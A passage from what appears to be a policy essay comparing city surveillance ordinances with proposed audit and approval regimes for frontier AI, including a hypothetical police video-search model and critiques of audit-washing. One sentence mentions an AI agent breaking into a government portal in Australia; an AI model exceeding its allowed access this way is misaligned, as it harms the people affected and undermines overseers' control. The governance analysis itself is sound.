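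Specialists can measure how often a model misidentifies people, but whether the police should be able to search a month of everyone's movements is a question about values, and an elected councillor has a better claim to answer it than an engineer does.

In June 2026, Amodei proposed this division of work, in which a qualified third party would test the largest models and the government would decide whether to block one. The testers could be a public agency or private organisations that the government authorises. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire and keep people with the right skills.

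The decision-maker also has to answer to the people at risk. If Seattle's cameras cause harm, most of it falls on Seattle's residents, who can vote the council out. When an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal in Australia, the people affected could not vote out officials in California. Harm that reaches other countries is a strong argument for national or international approval, and for a stricter standard than councils use.

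Refusing approval can also do more harm with AI, because a government that blocks a model may help a foreign competitor, whereas a council that turns down plate readers gives no other city an advantage. The United States also seems unlikely to adopt such powers soon. Amodei's June ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the latest version was received coolly outside Anthropic.

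The rules that apply during a review can matter more than the decision. San Francisco let departments keep using older tools without a policy, and some police equipment went unreviewed for more than five years. The same default would do more damage in AI because companies replace models quickly. Suppose a company replaces its main model every six months and a regulator takes nine months to review one. If the company can sell the model during the review, each review will end three months after the model's replacement comes out. If it has to wait, every model will be at least nine months old when customers get it.

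One solution is to review only what has changed. When New York's police switch to another maker's camera with the same function, they can update the existing policy. This approach works less well for AI, because two versions of a model can have the same purpose but very different abilities. The regulator could reuse much of the paperwork but would need to run the tests again.

### Monitoring, remedies and amendments

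San Francisco's departments filed their reports on time, but the reports contained almost nothing, and auditors in Seattle found that months of access logs were missing. AI companies could do better, because their models run on computers that can record every request. But the companies would control those records, as Seattle's transportation department controlled its logs.

The bigger difference is that AI systems change faster. Seattle's audit of its 2024 traffic cameras was still useful when it came out in September 2025, because most of the system hadn't changed. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, even if the model itself stays the same. For example, a company might connect the model to a new tool or relax a filter, which would change how the system behaves. They propose that findings lapse automatically when the assumptions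 behind them stop being true, and that a major release or serious incident trigger a new review.

Auditors can also check the wrong system. A laboratory may protect its public model well while staff use an internal version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. City auditors can also miss tools that aren't on their lists, such as Clearview, which the Seattle detective tried.

City agencies rarely lose a technology for violating the rules, and Detroit's residents waited nearly three years for a ruling that may bring no remedy. A ruling that slow would be even less useful if it concerned an AI model that its developer retires within a year. Fines might work better on companies than on police, because a police department pays with public money while a company's owners bear the loss. But the fines would have to be large. Karpf notes that Anthropic was boasting of a potential $30 trillion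 market as it prepared to sell shares. Such a company won't change its plans over California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation. Investors would worry much more about the EU's power to take a model off the market.

In San Diego and San Francisco, the officials who had to comply with the ordinances asked for many of the changes that weakened them. AI companies have the same motive, and they also have competition as a reason to weaken rules. A police department gains little by keeping data longer than neighbouring departments do, but a laboratory that drops a safeguard may be able to release a model sooner, which puts pressure on its competitors to do the same. Brundage and colleagues see a similar danger if only some developers accept audits, because careful companies would pay for them while the public remained exposed to risks from the others. Companies would therefore probably push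 harder to weaken AI rules than city officials pushed to weaken the ordinances.

### An invented case: a model that searches video

In this hypothetical case, a laboratory offers a video-search model to the police in an American city with no surveillance ordinance. The police have 500 cameras, about as many as PubliCola describes in the network at Seattle's crime centre. They keep footage for 30 days, the maximum Seattle allows for its street cameras, according to Seattle City Council's *Council approves pair of public safety technology bills* (2025).

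An officer types a description, such as a man in a green coat with a red backpack, and the model returns the clips that fit best. In the laboratory's own tests, the first result showed the wrong person in 4% of daytime searches and 18% of night-time searches. If officers ran 50 night-time searches a week, the first result would be wrong about nine times. Six months after the sale, the laboratory plans to add a feature that recognises people by how they walk.

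| Arrangement | Who could stop the sale | When | What they would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written rules | The laboratory, or the police by not buying | Before the sale | The laboratory has the test results; the police have what it tells them |
| Publish-and-follow law | The same two, and the Attorney General if the laboratory breaks its policy | The Attorney General acts only after a breach | The published policy, plus anything an employee or incident report reveals |
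| Advisory review | The laboratory or the police | Before the sale, with the reviewers' advice | The test results, unless the laboratory redacts them |
| Binding approval with risk tiers | A regulator, as well as the laboratory and the police | Before the sale, and again before any riskier use | The test results, the contract and the planned safeguards |

Under self-written rules, the laboratory's staff know about the 18% and can approve the sale anyway. They may be conscientious, but they work for the company that would get the money. The police could refuse to buy if they thought to ask about night-time searches. Residents might never hear about the contract.

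A law requiring AI laboratories to publish their policies and follow them would change little. California's law covers catastrophic risks, so a faulty police search tool falls outside it. Even a broader law might not help, because if the laboratory's policy promises only to test each product before selling it, the laboratory could ignore the results without breaking the law.

Advisory reviewers would see the 18% and might recommend limiting the tool to daytime footage, but the laboratory could still sell it for use at night. If the reviewers could publish the figure, the police chief would have to explain why officers were relying on those searches, and a reporter or defence lawyer could ask about it for years. This pressure would disappear if the laboratory had the right to redact the figure, as Anthropic had with non-public information in METR's November assessment.

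A regulator with binding power and risk tiers could treat the same model differently depending on its use. Counting cars at a junction would need no approval, but searching for a person would. The regulator might allow daytime searches if each had a case number, and refuse night-time searches until their error rate fell below 5%.

The new walking feature is a harder test than the original sale. Without binding approval, the laboratory could switch it on for every customer overnight. Binding approval would require a new decision, but a laboratory allowed to classify the feature itself could avoid that decision by calling it an improvement to the search function, much as New York's police put a robot dog under their camera policy. In the EU, the feature would probably count as biometric identification and might need a certificate once the high-risk rules apply.

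Seattle has faced much the same problem. In an ordinance on software for the city's crime centre, councillors approved the police department's uses and accepted a single impact report from 2024. Before the vote, The Urbanist reported that the software could, now or later, include tools that recognise people's gait or measure their height and weight, and that there was no clear way to review them. René Peters, co-chair of the city's surveillance working group, had complained that the proposal wasn't specific enough about what the technology could do.

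Amodei's federal plan wouldn't cover the invented product either. The government could block a model only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI, or automated research that speeds up those dangers. The scope is narrow partly to protect against political favouritism, but someone else would then have to decide about police searches.

The city council is the obvious body to decide whether the city's police should use the model. A regulator can measure the model's errors, but it doesn't know where the city has put its cameras or how officers there treat people they stop by mistake. Brundage and colleagues want checks on how particular customers use a model, in addition to audits of the developer. If the city had a surveillance ordinance, its council could refuse the purchase whatever rules applied to the laboratory. But the councillors would need the laboratory's figures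 to know about the model's night-time errors.

### Does approval legitimise surveillance?

Some opponents of police surveillance would reject even binding approval. Southerland reports their argument that an ordinance gives the police a series of steps to complete, after which they can answer every complaint by saying that the city has already reviewed the matter. White, in *Police Surveillance Can't Be Reformed. It Must Be Abolished*, calls the ordinances a dangerous compromise that lets the police expand their power. Supporters partly agree about what the laws do. Bruce (2026), in *Atlanta's surveillance network keeps growing. Hear what the people are saying*, campaigns for an ordinance in Atlanta and assures readers that it isn't a ban.

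Southerland accepts much of the criticism but thinks opponents of surveillance can still use these laws, partly because they expose tools nobody outside an agency knew about. Through Seattle's ordinance, a member of the working group learned that the transportation department was tracking cars and people by their devices' WiFi signals in order to manage traffic.

Southerland's evidence that the laws restrain the police is weaker. A member of the public told Oakland's privacy commission in 2020 that police had used cell-site simulators, which track phones, dozens of times in 2007 but only three times since the city passed its ordinance. These figures come from that one person, and courts had also begun to require warrants for the devices in the meantime. Better evidence is that all four cities Southerland studied have banned at least one surveillance technology.

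Restore the Fourth's *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances* defends the laws on tactical grounds. The campaign group considers reform and abolition compatible, and lets local groups choose what works at the time.

Both sides could cite San Diego. The city's procedure helped to legitimise its streetlight cameras in 2023, but the yearly review gave opponents another chance to challenge them, and the council withdrew its permission in 2026.

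Writers on AI audits make a similar criticism. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that a poor audit can excuse the harms it was supposed to reduce. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, an ICLR Blogposts essay, explains that this can happen when a company hires an auditor who picks measures the system can easily pass, after which the system counts as "certified". In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) say they think internal audits easily become "safety-washing". They consider external audits better, but think these need credible standards.

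An audit can also be accurate but check the wrong thing. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* discusses a health care model that selected patients for extra support by predicting their costs. Using a closer measure of medical need would have raised the share of Black patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Checking only how well the model predicted costs wouldn't have revealed the problem. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that a police search tool finds the right person without asking whether the police should be looking for that person.

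This criticism probably applies more strongly to AI companies than to police, because a company can profit from advertising an auditor's approval, while a police department can't profit from its council's. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help developers win cautious customers and get insurance. These benefits would encourage companies to accept audits, but also to look for easy ones. Brundage and colleagues see a warning in financial auditing, where Enron's collapse showed the danger of auditors who depend on a few large clients.

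Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, would require audits by professionals who follow set standards under government oversight. Brundage and colleagues would add a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. These measures would make it harder for companies to buy a favourable result, but companies would still deal mainly with auditors they know.

Uninvited outsiders are a useful addition to formal oversight. *Outsider Oversight*, by Raji, Xu and colleagues, argues that AI policy has neglected what other fields have learned about involving third parties. The AI Now Institute credits audits with galvanising public campaigns about harms from AI, but also notes that new policies have created a fast-growing audit business. In the cities, journalists, residents and records requests exposed most of the disputed uses of surveillance technology. A law that relied only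 on accredited auditors would lose much of the help that such outsiders provide.

### Wasted effort on low risks

Another complaint is that approval takes too much work. SCC Insight's *Surveillance technology ordinance collapsing under its own bureaucratic weight* (2019) described a big, slow bureaucracy in Seattle nearly two years after the council passed its law. The San Francisco Controller's Office reached a similar conclusion about approval for a device that counts park visitors.

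Brundage and colleagues apply the same point to AI. They propose several levels of audit because a single type would be too weak for the most dangerous systems or too burdensome for the rest. Abolitionists might reply that levels make it even easier to approve a tool with little scrutiny. That worry is fair if the applicant chooses the level, but much less so if an outside body does.

Risk tiers are harder to design for AI than for cameras because a general-purpose model has many uses. A model that summarises meetings is low-risk until a customer connects it to a camera network. San Jose's approach of rating uses rather than products would help, but a developer with millions of customers can't submit every use for approval. A workable system would probably require advance approval for a short list of uses, such as police searches for people, and rely on monitoring for everything else.

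### Limits of the evidence

Bruce counts 26 places with a surveillance ordinance, but most of the detailed evidence comes from five: Seattle, Oakland, Berkeley, San Francisco and San Diego. All are on the West Coast, and most have active privacy groups that attend meetings, request records and sue. An advisory board in a small town without such groups might find much less.

Nobody has run a controlled comparison of cities with and without ordinances. Cities choose whether to adopt one, and those that do may differ from the rest in ways that also affect what their police buy. A city whose residents distrust surveillance might have bought fewer cameras even without a law. But a city may pass a law because its police already have a lot of equipment. These differences would bias a comparison in opposite directions, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

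Many of the accounts come from people with a stake in the outcome. Southerland wants to end police surveillance, Hofer has sued Oakland, and police departments write reports about tools they want to keep. Official audits are usually more reliable, but San Francisco's used small convenience samples. Southerland also points out that minutes and reports aren't always clear, and that nobody may ever learn whether the police gave up a tool because of the law.

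There is even less evidence on AI. METR's deepest assessment covers one company, and the public can't see most of the key evidence. California's law has been in effect for less than a year. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the state's choices about how to implement it to affect AI governance elsewhere. Neither California nor New York has an approval process for frontier models, so neither state has a refusal rate to compare with the cities'.

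Some findings need less evidence than others. San Diego's purchase of Nova is enough to show that an exemption for analysis software can let a powerful tool avoid review, and anyone drafting an AI law can learn from it. But we would need evidence from many more cities to establish how often an advisory board changes a council's mind, or whether ordinances lead police to buy less.
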